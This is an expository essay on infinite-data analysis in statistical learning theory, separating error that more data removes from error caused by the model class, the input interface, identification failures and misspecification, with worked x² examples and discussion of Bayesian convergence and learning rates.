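# Infinite-data analysis: telling errors that more data can fix from errors it cannot

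## What more data can and cannot fix

Infinite-data analysis is a method for finding out why a learning system makes errors. The analyst works out how much error would remain if the system trained on unlimited examples of the same kind, with everything else unchanged. If little error would remain, the system had too few examples, but if much would remain, there is another cause. The model may be unable to express the right rule, or its inputs may lack the information needed to determine the answer. The distinction matters because data costs money, and more of it will not fix the second kind of error.

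The idea belongs to statistical learning theory, the study of how well rules learned from examples work on new cases. In a small problem that illustrates its terms, x is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and y equals x² plus random noise with mean zero and variance 0.01. A learner receives pairs of x and y, and must then predict y for new values of x.

### Risk and the best attainable risk

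A *loss* is the penalty for a single prediction. Here it is the squared difference between the prediction and y, so predicting 0.5 when y is 0.7 gives a loss of 0.04. *Risk* is the expected loss on new cases from a stated distribution. A predictor that always predicts 1/3, the average of x², has a risk of about 0.099.

The learner can't compute a risk because it doesn't know the distribution. It has only a *sample*, a finite set of examples, and usually picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on that sample. It picks from a *model class*, the set of functions that the model can express, such as all straight lines or all the functions that a particular neural network can compute with different weights.

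The *Bayes risk* is the lowest risk that any predictor, from any class, can reach using a given input. In the example, the best predictor from x is x², and its risk is 0.01, the variance of the disturbance.

A learning method is *consistent* if it converges to the best attainable answer as the sample grows without limit. "Best attainable" usually means the best in the method's class of hypotheses, as it does in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) add that the usual analysis assumes the class contains the right one. Least squares, which minimises the average squared loss on the sample, is consistent for straight lines, but on this problem it converges to a bad answer, a flat line at height 1/3.

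### Measuring information

Some errors come from missing information, so the analysis also needs a way to measure information. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty about an outcome. It is minus the sum of p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another.

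An input can carry information without any of it helping to predict the target. For example, whether x is positive and whether |x| exceeds 0.5 each have one bit of entropy. The sign of x has no mutual information with x², because x and −x have the same square. Whether |x| exceeds 0.5 has one bit of mutual information with x², because it determines whether x² exceeds 0.25.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far a probability forecast Q is from the true distribution P. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For two bell curves with means θ and μ and the same variance σ², it equals (θ − μ)²/(2σ²). *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to convert estimation errors into information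 lost. In the x² problem, a forecast with the right variance and a centre that is off by 0.1 has a divergence of 0.5 in natural-log units. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, defined in *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) as the divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

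### The standard split

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, take the amount by which a trained model's risk exceeds the Bayes risk, and divide it into parts. *Approximation error* is the gap between the best member of the model class and the best predictor that uses the same input. *Estimation error* is the further loss from choosing on a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. *Optimisation error* is the effect of stopping the training procedure before it has found the model that fits the sample best. With the Bayes risk added back, under its usual name of noise, the split reads:

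risk = noise + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The error terms have different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because the learner must choose among more candidates using a finite sample. More examples lower the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet's bound on it falls roughly as d/n in favourable cases and only as √(d/n) in unfavourable ones, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of examples. Ten times the data therefore cuts the bound by a factor of about ten in the first case and about three in the second.

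Bottou and Bousquet were mostly interested in the last term, optimisation error. When computing time is the limit rather than data, a learner can reach a lower risk by optimising less exactly and processing more examples. In a system with plenty of data, optimisation may well cause more of the remaining error than sampling does.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give a version of the split for neural networks that is an upper bound instead of an exact sum. They define statistical error as the largest gap between average loss on the sample and true risk for any model in the class. They count it twice because the sample can make the model that the learner picks look better than it is, and the best model in the class look worse than it is. Many of the guarantees that they review also assume that the optimisation error is zero, which simplifies the mathematics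 but is rarely true of a large network.

Unlimited data removes only the estimation error, so optimisation error can remain. Suppose training on the x² problem always halts when the coefficient on x² reaches 0.9 instead of 1, with the constant term adjusted to match. The excess squared error is then about 0.0009 whether there are a hundred examples or a billion, but further training steps would remove it.

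This division resembles the one between bias and variance, but Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that they are not the same. Bias depends on the average model that a procedure produces, while approximation error depends on the best model in the class. For example, a procedure that fits quadratics but shrinks every coefficient towards zero has bias on this problem but no approximation error.

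### The missing term

The Bayes risk in the standard split is defined for whatever input the model receives, so the formula does not show what information was lost before the input reached the model.

Let W stand for all the information relevant to the answer, and Z for the part or version of it that reaches the model. Between the two lies the *interface*, which covers everything through which information reaches the model or leaves it: prompts, tokens, sensors, the format of feedback, the permitted outputs. Write B(W) and B(Z) for the Bayes risks from the two inputs. The loss on the input side, the *interface term*, is B(Z) − B(W), and the split now has five terms:

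risk = B(W) + [B(Z) − B(W)] + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Information theorists have studied the new term as the excess minimum risk, which is the best risk from a degraded observation minus the best risk from the full one (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025, *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*). It is never negative, because anyone who holds W can run it through the same interface to obtain Z and then apply the best predictor from Z. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves this as a lemma for any loss function. A predictor that has only Z may do worse than the best predictor from W, because it cannot recover what the interface discarded.

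The standard split counts the interface term as noise, which textbooks often misleadingly call irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of points overlap when the learner has only one feature, so the uncertainty in the overlap looks like pure chance. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly and removes that uncertainty. They conclude that the distinction between chance and ignorance depends on the setting, meaning the inputs, the outputs, the model class and the distribution.

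*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same separation for measurement error. If the camera blurs a scene, the apparent randomness of the label given the image is the randomness given the sharp scene plus the randomness added by the blur. Even B(W) is somewhat suspect, because the analyst decides what counts as relevant. If a draught in the laboratory causes the disturbance in y, installing a draught sensor enlarges W and reduces the noise below 0.01.

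*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, advises collecting more samples to reduce ignorance and measuring more features per sample to reduce apparent randomness. This works on average, but an extra feature can make the outcome of a single case less certain. For example, a property may look almost certain not to sell until the learner is told that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which moves the probability of a sale towards one half. Adding features can also increase the need for data because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, it gives the learner more to estimate.

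Writers also disagree about whether to call approximation error irreducible. *Position* (2025), which discusses uncertainty in language-model agents, observes that some use "irreducible" for any error that remains with infinite data, while others use it only for error that no possible model could remove. A straight line's error on the x² problem is irreducible in the first sense but not in the second. It is safer to say which input and model class are held fixed.

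### One problem, three failures

The x² problem can produce each failure on its own.

If the model is a straight line that receives x, the best line is flat at 1/3, because the relation is symmetric about zero and any slope does as much harm on one side as good on the other. Its excess squared error is the variance of x², which is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, and all of it is approximation error. Fitting the line to 100 examples adds only about 0.0025, which is all that more data can remove. Adding a squared term to the model removes the approximation error. An engineer might do this by supplying x² as an extra input column. This expands the set of functions the model can express, but it doesn't repair the interface. Since x² is computable from x, the Bayes risk stays the same.

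If a quadratic model's input is replaced with a single bit, coded 1 if |x| exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the model can still represent any function of that bit, because a quadratic can take any two values at two points. Its best predictions are the averages of x² within each group, 1/12 when the bit is 0 and 7/12 when it is 1. The variance of x² is 1/180 in the first group and 17/360 in the second. The groups are equally common, so the excess is the mean of these variances, 19/720, or about 0.026.

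An analyst who has only the bit would estimate the noise variance at 0.036 instead of 0.01, and would see no sign that almost three quarters of that estimate came from the interface. A second bit, showing which half of its group |x| is in, would reduce the excess over 0.01 to about 0.007. If the second bit gave the sign of x instead, the excess would not change. The size of the term also depends on the question. The first bit is enough for someone who only wants to know whether x² exceeds 0.25.

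The last model is a quadratic that takes x itself as input. The class of quadratics contains the true function and the input is complete, so with exact fitting only estimation error remains. For least squares, this error is approximately the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples it is about 0.01 × 3/100, or 0.0003. With 10,000 it is about 0.000003, and it tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

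The table shows how much each model's squared error exceeds 0.01 after each repair. The figures are large-sample approximations for least squares. "Larger class" means adding one more power of the input.

| Model | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 100 examples, larger class | 100 examples, x as the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in x | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.0003 | no change |
| Quadratic in the bit | 0.027 | 0.026 | no change | 0.0003 |
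| Quadratic in x | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 0.0004 | no change |

A hundred times more data barely changes the errors in the first two rows, but divides those in the third by a hundred. The larger class does slightly worse in the third row because it adds a coefficient to estimate and there was no approximation error for it to remove.

These limits are exact because the distribution is known. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a real model's data, so researchers estimate the limit from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of a series of training runs.

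### Unlimited data of which kind

The analysis so far assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the new cases. If they don't, even the estimation error may not vanish as the number of examples grows.

Suppose every training example has x between 0 and 1, while the new cases still range from −1 to 1. The functions x² and x|x| agree on all the training examples but have opposite signs when x is negative. A flexible model that settles on x|x| instead of x² has an excess squared error of 0.4, however many such examples it gets. Statisticians and economists have long studied this problem as a failure of *identification*, which requires that the full distribution of the observable data determine the answer to the question. A learner restricted to quadratics would avoid this error, because x|x| isn't a quadratic.

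*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simpler example. A hidden fair coin fixes the label at x = 1, but all the training examples are at x = 0, where the labels are flips of a different coin. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty about the label at x = 1 and still has one bit after any number of these examples, yet a single observation at x = 1 would remove it. Young concludes that we can call an uncertainty reducible only relative to a way of collecting data. In the x² case, one example near x = −1 would be enough, because y would be near 1 if the rule is x² and near −1 if it is x|x|.

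## What a failure with unlimited data proves, and what a success leaves open

### Identification before estimation

Economists asked what unlimited data would settle long before machine learning became a large field. In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) credit Working and Wright with first raising the question, between 1915 and 1928. Koopmans (1949) named the problem in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* and explained it with a market for a single good.

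Supply and demand curves both shift at random from one period to the next, and an economist observes only the price and quantity where they cross. Suppose that, apart from the random shifts, buyers want 10 − p units at price p and sellers offer 2 + p, so that the price averages 4 and the quantity 6. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows both equations and mixes them. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result, 7.33 − p/3, as demand. He then adds two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply and presents the result, 5.2 + 0.2p, as supply. Both false curves slope the right way and fit every observation as well as the true ones, so no number of observations can show that they are false.

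The false curves do no harm to someone who only wants to forecast prices in the same market. But if a government taxes the good at 1 per unit, they predict that sales will fall from 6 to 5.875, when sales would fall to 5.5.

Koopmans separated identification from sampling error by supposing that the economist already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample provides. Any question that this knowledge still leaves open is a problem of identification. Koopmans described the subject as "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject".

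His examples include two repairs, neither of which is a larger sample. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it, an economist can identify the demand curve by recording rainfall, because any mixture of the two equations would contain rainfall and the true demand equation does not. The supply curve stays undetermined until the economist also assumes that the random shifts in supply and demand are independent. This assumption needs no new data, but if it is false, the estimated supply curve will be wrong however large the sample.

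Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, states the general rule that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem. Solving one requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. He also gives a reason to study identification first. When the distribution of the data determines the answer, someone who knows that distribution can choose the best action, and nobody can do better with only a sample. Identification analysis therefore gives an upper bound on what any sample can achieve, and this bound is often easier to compute than the exact performance at a given sample size.

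### The argument from failure

Infinite-data analysis applies the same reasoning to a learning system. Fix a distribution of cases, a loss, a model class and an interface. The argument then runs:

1. Whatever sample the learner trains on, it ends up with some member of the model class, which receives new cases through the interface.
2. Every member of the class, used through that interface, has a risk of at least r under the stated distribution and loss.
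3. The value of r does not depend on the number of training examples.
4. The value of r is higher than the user can accept.
5. Therefore no sample of the same kind, however large, will bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a lucky sample can't change it, because r is a lower limit for every model in the class. A model may still score better than r on a short test by chance. In practice, the value of r is the doubtful premise. An analyst who has only seen one training procedure level off can't rule out optimisation error, so the conclusion applies only to data fed to that procedure.

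Cases where the data leave the question undecided need a separate argument, because the class may well contain a good predictor. The learner that saw only values of x between 0 and 1 might still correctly pick x² over x|x| and have no excess error. But it can't guarantee this, because any method that picks the right rule when the truth is x² picks the wrong one when the truth is x|x|, which gives a squared error of 0.4. Predicting zero for every negative x gives a squared error of 0.1 whichever rule is true, and no predictor has a lower worst-case error over these two candidates.

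Manski points out that choosing at random can help in such cases. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, one of which is better by one unit, but even unlimited data cannot show which. Choosing either treatment risks a loss of one unit, while tossing a coin makes the expected loss half a unit, whichever treatment is better. A finite sample is also random, so the doctor can use it in place of the coin. An upper bound on performance that ignores randomised choice could therefore be lower than what someone with a finite sample can achieve.

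### Four things to hold fixed

A claim that more data can't help is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution, the loss, the model class and the interface. The x² problem shows what goes wrong when any of these is left out.

The best straight-line fit to x² has an excess squared error of 0.089 when x ranges from −1 to 1. If the examples and the new cases all lie between 0 and 1, the best line's excess is 1/180, or about 0.006, a sixteenth as much. Whether a straight line can learn x² well enough for a user's purposes may therefore depend on the range of x in that user's cases.

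Changing the loss can remove the error completely. The flat line at 1/3 is never more than 2/3 away from x², so it makes no errors for a user who accepts any answer within 0.7 of x². A conclusion about average squared error may therefore not hold for a user who counts only large errors.

The model class is easy to misdescribe because many methods enlarge it as they get more data. Suppose a program fits a straight line to small samples but adds a squared term once it has 1,000 examples, and going from 500 examples to 5,000 removes almost all of its excess error. An analyst who had described the program as "a straight line" would have predicted that more data wouldn't help. The argument still holds for each class, but the prediction was wrong because the program switched to a larger class.

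If the interface gives a model only one bit, showing whether |x| exceeds 0.5, the model cannot reduce its excess below 0.026. If the model can instead make ten such queries about the same x, setting the threshold each time, it can halve the remaining range with each answer and locate |x| to within about a thousandth, without more training data. A critic who tested the model with one query per case would find a real limit of the test format but might blame it on the model.

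### Convergence and the choice of a method

If the error vanishes as the data grows without limit, some amount of data would be enough, but that amount may be more than anyone could collect. Philosophers faced this problem when they tried to justify induction, the practice of inferring unobserved cases from observed ones.

In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach accepted David Hume's argument that nobody can prove induction will work, but defended induction as the best bet. His rule estimates the long-run frequency of a property as the fraction of observed cases that have it, and updates the estimate with each new case. If a long-run frequency exists, then by the definition of a limit, for any margin of error, however small, the estimates eventually come within that margin and stay there. If no long-run frequency exists, Reichenbach argued, no other method would have found one.

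Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents the argument with a crystal gazer as the rival. If nature is regular enough, induction must succeed, while crystal gazing may or may not. If the crystal gazer kept making correct predictions, her record would be a regularity that induction could use, so induction works if any method does.

Salmon thought this the most promising reply to Hume, but found that it has "the serious defect of equally justifying too wide a variety of rules". If a rule adds to the observed frequency a correction that shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, it has the same limit as Reichenbach's rule. One such rule estimates 0.99 for the first million observations, whatever they are, and follows the observed frequency after that. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, Reichenbach's rule gives 0.5 and this one gives 0.99. More generally, for any finite number of tosses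 and any estimate between 0 and 1, some convergent rule gives that estimate after that many tosses. Convergence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one estimate to another after any finite number of tosses.

Reichenbach knew that his argument covered infinitely many rules and chose his own because it was the simplest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon replied that simplicity can decide only between equivalent options, and that these rules are not equivalent because they do not converge uniformly. That is, there is no single stage by which all of them have come within a given distance of the limit.

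Salmon then looked for further conditions that would exclude the rivals. One was that an estimate should not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. This excludes a rule that adds one imaginary observation of each colour before computing frequencies. If six of ten balls are red, the rule gives 7/12 for red when the other balls count as "not red", but 7/13 when they count as blue or green.

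Ian Hacking showed that singling out Reichenbach's rule requires stronger versions of Salmon's conditions, plus the condition that the order of the observations must not matter. A rule that counts only the later half of the observations has the same limit as Reichenbach's but breaks this added condition, and it would be sensible for a coin that wears down with use. Whether order matters therefore depends on the coin, and Salmon accepted that Reichenbach could not assume such facts in an argument meant for people who know nothing yet. Salmon later suggested treating the condition as a hypothesis to test. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, still defends Reichenbach, but only for the claim that induction is optimal, meaning never worse than the alternatives and possibly better, which is weaker than the claim that it is reliable.

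In machine learning, two training methods may both be consistent but perform very differently at the sample size a project can collect. Choosing between them requires either measurements at that size or assumptions about the problem.

### Bayesian convergence and its critics

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive, and updates it by the rules of probability to get a *posterior*. People often say that the choice of prior doesn't matter much because the data will eventually overwhelm it, and two theorems make this idea precise.

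Joseph Doob's convergence theorem dates from 1953, and *Deceptive Credences* (2020) restates it. The theorem applies to any countably additive prior and any hypothesis that the complete infinite sequence of data would settle. The posterior probability of the hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the prior itself gives probability zero. A prior is countably additive if, for any list of mutually exclusive possibilities, even an infinite one, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

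David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved theorem two in 1962. If two learners' priors agree about which events have probability zero, then, with probability one under both priors, the largest difference between their forecasts of any future event shrinks to zero as they see more and more shared data. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, calls the theorem a deeper expression of the idea that evidence triumphs over prior opinion.

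Neither theorem gives a sample size. Suppose one learner thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely, and a second is as confident the coin is fair as if she had already seen a million heads and a million tails. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the first estimates the chance of heads at 0.89 and the second at 0.50002. Both theorems apply to these learners, so their estimates will eventually agree.

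The exceptional set has drawn more criticism than the missing sample size. *Pride and Probability* (2024) lists Clark Glymour, John Earman, Kevin Kelly and Gordon Belot among those who regard the convergence theorems as a weakness of the Bayesian view. Glymour objected in 1980 that the theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. Earman added in 1992 that "almost surely" means with probability one under the learner's own prior, and that long-run results imply nothing about the short or medium run.

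Someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three satisfies Doob's theorem even if she is wrong, because her prior gives probability zero to every case in which she would be wrong. David Freedman proved a stronger result in 1963, in which success depends on the true chances instead of the prior. For a process with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true chances with probability one if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. A prior that spreads its probability over all the possibilities meets this condition whatever the true chances are, but the coin prior meets it only if the true chance of heads is one in three.

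In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that dogmatic priors are not the only problem, because with infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors fail to converge for typical hypotheses. He also considers a learner who sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and must judge whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. Suppose her prior is open-minded, meaning that after any finite string of digits, some continuation would raise her probability for "rational" above one half and another would lower it below. Suppose also that two players take turns adding blocks of digits to the sequence. On every turn, the second player can add digits that push the learner's probability above one half and then digits that pull it back below, so it never settles, whatever the first player does.

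Topologists count a set of sequences as very large, and call it typical, if the second player can always force the outcome into it. Failure is typical in this sense for this learner, yet by Doob's theorem she must be certain of success. Belot calls this arrogance and blames it on the Bayesian account of rationality, because she cannot avoid it. He contrasts her with a learner who must work out from coin tosses whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. A Bayesian can readily admit that no tosses distinguish these, because the theorem requires confidence only where the infinite sequence would settle the question.

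Kelly's formal learning theory attributes part of the failure to the question itself. The theory's standard for success is that a method, Bayesian or not, must reach the right answer on every sequence that the background assumptions allow. No method can do this for the rational-number problem. If a method is shown only zeros until it answers "rational", then the digits of an irrational number until it answers "irrational", then zeros again, and so on, it either gets stuck on a wrong answer at some stage or keeps changing its answer forever. Kelly criticized the convergence theorems, and his standard is stricter than theirs because it allows no exceptional set. But his result does show that Bayesians are no worse at this problem than anyone else. Belot's remaining complaint is that Bayesians are certain they will reach the right answer.

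Huttegger answers that complaint in three ways. First, open-mindedness in Belot's sense is always relative to one question, and no prior can be open-minded about every question at once. Second, topological largeness differs from probability, and a rational person need not give a set positive probability just because it is topologically large. His third and main point is that nobody observes an infinite sequence. Infinite sequences are idealisations of very long finite ones, and Belot's failures depend on distinctions that nobody could draw from finitely many observations.

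The dispute has since become more technical. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problem in which Bayesian convergence is topologically typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't. Others have tried to design priors that allow for the possibility of failure, but *Deceptive Credences* argues that these priors are deceptive rather than modest.

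Huttegger's main reply is persuasive against the charge of arrogance, but it makes the sample size more important. If an infinite sequence stands for a long finite one, a user needs to know how long the finite one must be. Doob's theorem implies that, for any tolerance, the learner can be 99% sure of being within it after some finite number of observations. That number depends on the prior and the hypothesis, and the theorem puts no limit on it. The theorem also gives no guarantee to a Bayesian whose model class leaves out the truth.

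### How slow learning can be

In *classification*, the learner must label each case 0 or 1. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods, including ones that copy the labels of nearby examples, are universally consistent, meaning that the method's error converges to the Bayes risk for every distribution. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi showed in 1996 that universal consistency guarantees no particular speed of convergence. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states the result this way: for every learning method and every rate of decline towards zero, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method's expected error is at least that high at infinitely many sample sizes. This is true even when a perfect classifier exists.

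Suppose, for example, that each case is a whole number, the labels follow no pattern, and the chance of a number larger than k is 1/log₂(k + 2). A method that memorises labels will eventually have seen almost all the numbers that come up, so its error tends to zero. But after n examples it has seen at most n different numbers, and it can only guess the labels of the rest. After a million examples, unseen numbers still make up at least 5% of new cases, so the average error is at least 2.5%. After a billion, the minimum is still about 1.7%. The error would fall even more slowly if the distribution had a longer tail, and the user can't tell beforehand which distribution the cases come from.

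By the theorem, every learning method has some distribution on which it learns slowly, but which distribution that is can depend on the method. The theorem therefore rules out a guaranteed learning speed that holds for every problem, but it doesn't imply that learning is slow on any particular one.

Bousquet and colleagues studied the case where the analyst also knows that some class of classifiers contains ones with error as close to zero as desired. They call a class learnable at a given rate if a single method, for every distribution that meets this condition, keeps the expected error below a curve of that shape at all sample sizes. The constants in the curve may depend on the distribution. They proved that, apart from a few trivial classes, exactly three best possible rates exist: exponential, where the error shrinks like e⁻ⁿ; linear, where it shrinks like 1/n; and arbitrarily slow.

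*Threshold rules*, which label a number 1 if it is at or above some cut-off, illustrate the difference between exponential and linear rates. In a game, an opponent names a number, hears either label, then names another, and continues for as long as every string of answers still fits some rule in the class. If the cut-off can be any real number, the rate is linear, because there is always another number between the two that bracket the cut-off and the opponent can go on for ever. If the cut-off must be a positive whole number, the rate is exponential, because a single label of 1 leaves only finitely many candidates and the game can't continue indefinitely along every path. The class of all classifiers (strictly, all measurable ones) has arbitrarily slow rates because it permits a stronger version of the game, in which the opponent names ever larger groups of numbers and every combination of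 labels within each group remains possible.

Even an exponential rate may be of little practical use, because its constants are unknown. Take a class of 1,000 classifiers, one of which is perfect, and let ε be the lowest error among the imperfect ones, which the user usually doesn't know. The chance that some imperfect classifier makes no mistakes on n examples is at most 1,000 × (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1, this bound is below 3% after 100 examples. If ε is 0.001, reaching the same bound takes about 10,500 examples.

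The learning rate also depends on the method. Bousquet and colleagues show that for some classes where the best possible learning rate is exponential, a learner that picks any classifier that fits the sample can learn arbitrarily slowly.

A guarantee that gives a sample size in advance has to be *uniform*, meaning that the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. Classical theory provides such a guarantee for classes with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. When the class contains a perfect classifier, some method's expected error is at most roughly the VC dimension divided by the number of examples, whatever the distribution. When the VC dimension is infinite, no uniform guarantee exists.

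A class of classifiers can be learnable at an exponential rate even when no sample size guarantees low error for every distribution. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, the possible inputs are divided into separate groups of one point, two points, three points and so on, and each classifier assigns the label 1 to some set of points within a single group. For any fixed distribution, the error eventually falls exponentially as examples are added. But someone with 1,000 examples may face a group of a million equally likely points and will have seen at most a thousandth of them.

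Real model classes rarely contain a perfect classifier. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extend the results to this case by measuring how far the error exceeds the best that the class can do. They find four possible rates:

| Class | Best rate that holds for every distribution |
|---|---|
| Finite | exponential |
| Infinite, such as thresholds at whole numbers | as close to exponential as desired, but not quite exponential |
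| Infinite, such as thresholds at any real number | faster than 1/√n, by a margin that may be as small as one likes |
| Infinite, such as all classifiers | arbitrarily slow |

The same questioning games determine which category each infinite class falls into. For example, the class of real-valued thresholds has a rate of 1/n if the analyst assumes that a perfect threshold exists, but a rate only slightly better than 1/√n without that assumption. The class of all classifiers is still guaranteed to succeed in the limit for every distribution, but the guarantee doesn't specify a sample size.

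Bousquet and colleagues note that practitioners usually find the speed of learning by training on larger and larger samples from the same source and measuring the error each time. These measurements trace the learning curve for the one distribution the practitioners face.

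## Errors set by the model class

Real model classes rarely contain the true distribution, a problem called *misspecification*. Even then, a learner with unlimited data usually converges.

### The closest member

*Maximum likelihood* picks the member of the class that gives the observed data the highest probability. That is the member with the lowest average *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. As the sample grows, the average log-loss of a forecast Q tends to its cross-entropy. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses the standard identity for it, in which P is the true distribution:

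cross-entropy = entropy of P + KL divergence of Q from P

The entropy of P doesn't depend on which Q the learner picks, so with unlimited data the member of the model class closest to P in KL divergence has the lowest log-loss. Halbert White proved in 1982 that, under standard conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to this member. Robert Berk had proved a Bayesian version in 1966, in which the posterior concentrates on the closest member, or on several if they tie.

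Suppose a learner fits a straight line to the x² problem and also estimates the variance of the noise. The line converges to the flat one at 1/3, as before. The variance estimate converges to 0.099, ten times the true value, because it includes the variation from the curve that a straight line can't fit. If x ranges from 0 to 1 instead, the fitted line converges to x − 1/6. A learner whose class contained x² would converge to the same rule for both ranges.

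The member of the model class closest to the truth in KL divergence may be a poor choice under another loss. Suppose an event happens on 5% of days and the class contains only two forecasts, 0.1% and 20%. The 0.1% forecast has a divergence from the truth of 0.148 in natural-log units and the 20% forecast has 0.094, so maximum likelihood converges to 20%. This happens because log-loss heavily penalises a near-zero forecast when the event occurs. But the excess squared error of the 20% forecast is 0.0225, about nine times that of the 0.1% forecast.

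### When Bayesian averaging makes things worse

A Bayesian learner can become very confident in a wrong model. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, equally far from the truth: that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about a million to one for one of the wrong hypotheses. Later tosses will eventually reverse the odds, and do so repeatedly. Weighting the two hypotheses equally would give the correct forecast of 50%, but the posterior rarely stays near equal weights.

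In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a more surprising failure in ordinary linear regression. In their simulations, a coin toss decided whether each data point lay exactly at zero or followed a simple linear rule with noise. Each model in the class assumed the same amount of noise at every point, so the class contained the right regression line but not the right distribution. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly poor models with more input variables, and its predictions had a higher squared error than those of the closest model in the class. The points at zero caused this failure, even though every good model fits them perfectly.

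This happens because an average of several distributions can lie outside the class and be closer to the truth than any member, like the equal average of the two coins. Bayes' rule weights a group of models according to the log-loss of their average forecast, so it can give more weight to a large group whose members are individually bad. The average then has low log-loss but implies a poor regression line. If the list of input variables is fixed and finite, Berk's theorem implies that the posterior should eventually recover, but this may take a large sample.

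Grünwald and van Ommen address this problem by raising the likelihood to a power below one, which they call the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.5, 100 observations count as 50. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data by checking how well single models drawn from the posterior, rather than their average, would have predicted each new observation. In their simulations, this largely removed the problem.

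### The cost of merging cases

A language model turns its prompt into an internal representation, a list of numbers, and computes the probabilities of the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from it. If two different prompts produce the same representation, they get the same probabilities, whatever the later layers do. The input contained the difference between the prompts, but the representation lost it.

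Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, gives the exact cost. Let π be the true distribution of the next token given the whole prompt, z the representation, and π̄(z) the average of π over all prompts that produce z. Even with the best possible output layer, the excess log-loss is:

excess = average over prompts of KL(π ‖ π̄(z))

Dalla Riva proves the same formula from the cross-entropy identity, since the single forecast with the lowest log-loss for a group of merged cases is the group's average.

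Suppose a model must predict whether a reply is "yes" or "no". Ann says yes nine times in ten and Bob three times in ten, and they write equally often. The prompt names the writer, but the representation drops the name, so the model must give both writers the same forecast. The best one is a 60% chance of yes. The divergence of this forecast from the true probabilities is 0.326 bits for Ann's replies and 0.265 for Bob's, so the excess averages 0.296 bits per reply. More replies from Ann and Bob won't reduce it.

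If Ann writes nine replies in ten, the best merged forecast rises to 84% and the average excess falls to 0.124 bits. But the excess is about one bit on each of Bob's replies, against 0.02 on Ann's. Dalla Riva predicts that pressure towards simpler representations will first remove the distinctions that contribute least to the average. A distinction that matters only in rare cases may be one of these.

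How much merging cases raises the loss also depends on the training contexts. Dalla Riva shows that merging adds no training loss exactly when the merged cases have the same next-token distribution in almost every training context. If the training data never include a question on which Ann and Bob differ, a model that merges them can reach the lowest possible training loss and still fail when users ask such a question. Dalla Riva also argues that examples in the prompt cannot let a frozen transformer tell apart cases it otherwise could not, but adapting its weights to each task can.

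Dalla Riva checked the formula on small problems built from translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the computed excess matched it exactly. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show what large models merge.

Some training methods reward a model for predicting its own next internal state. Hong describes the extreme case in which that state never changes. The model then predicts it perfectly, but the best token forecast from a constant state is the overall frequency of each token.

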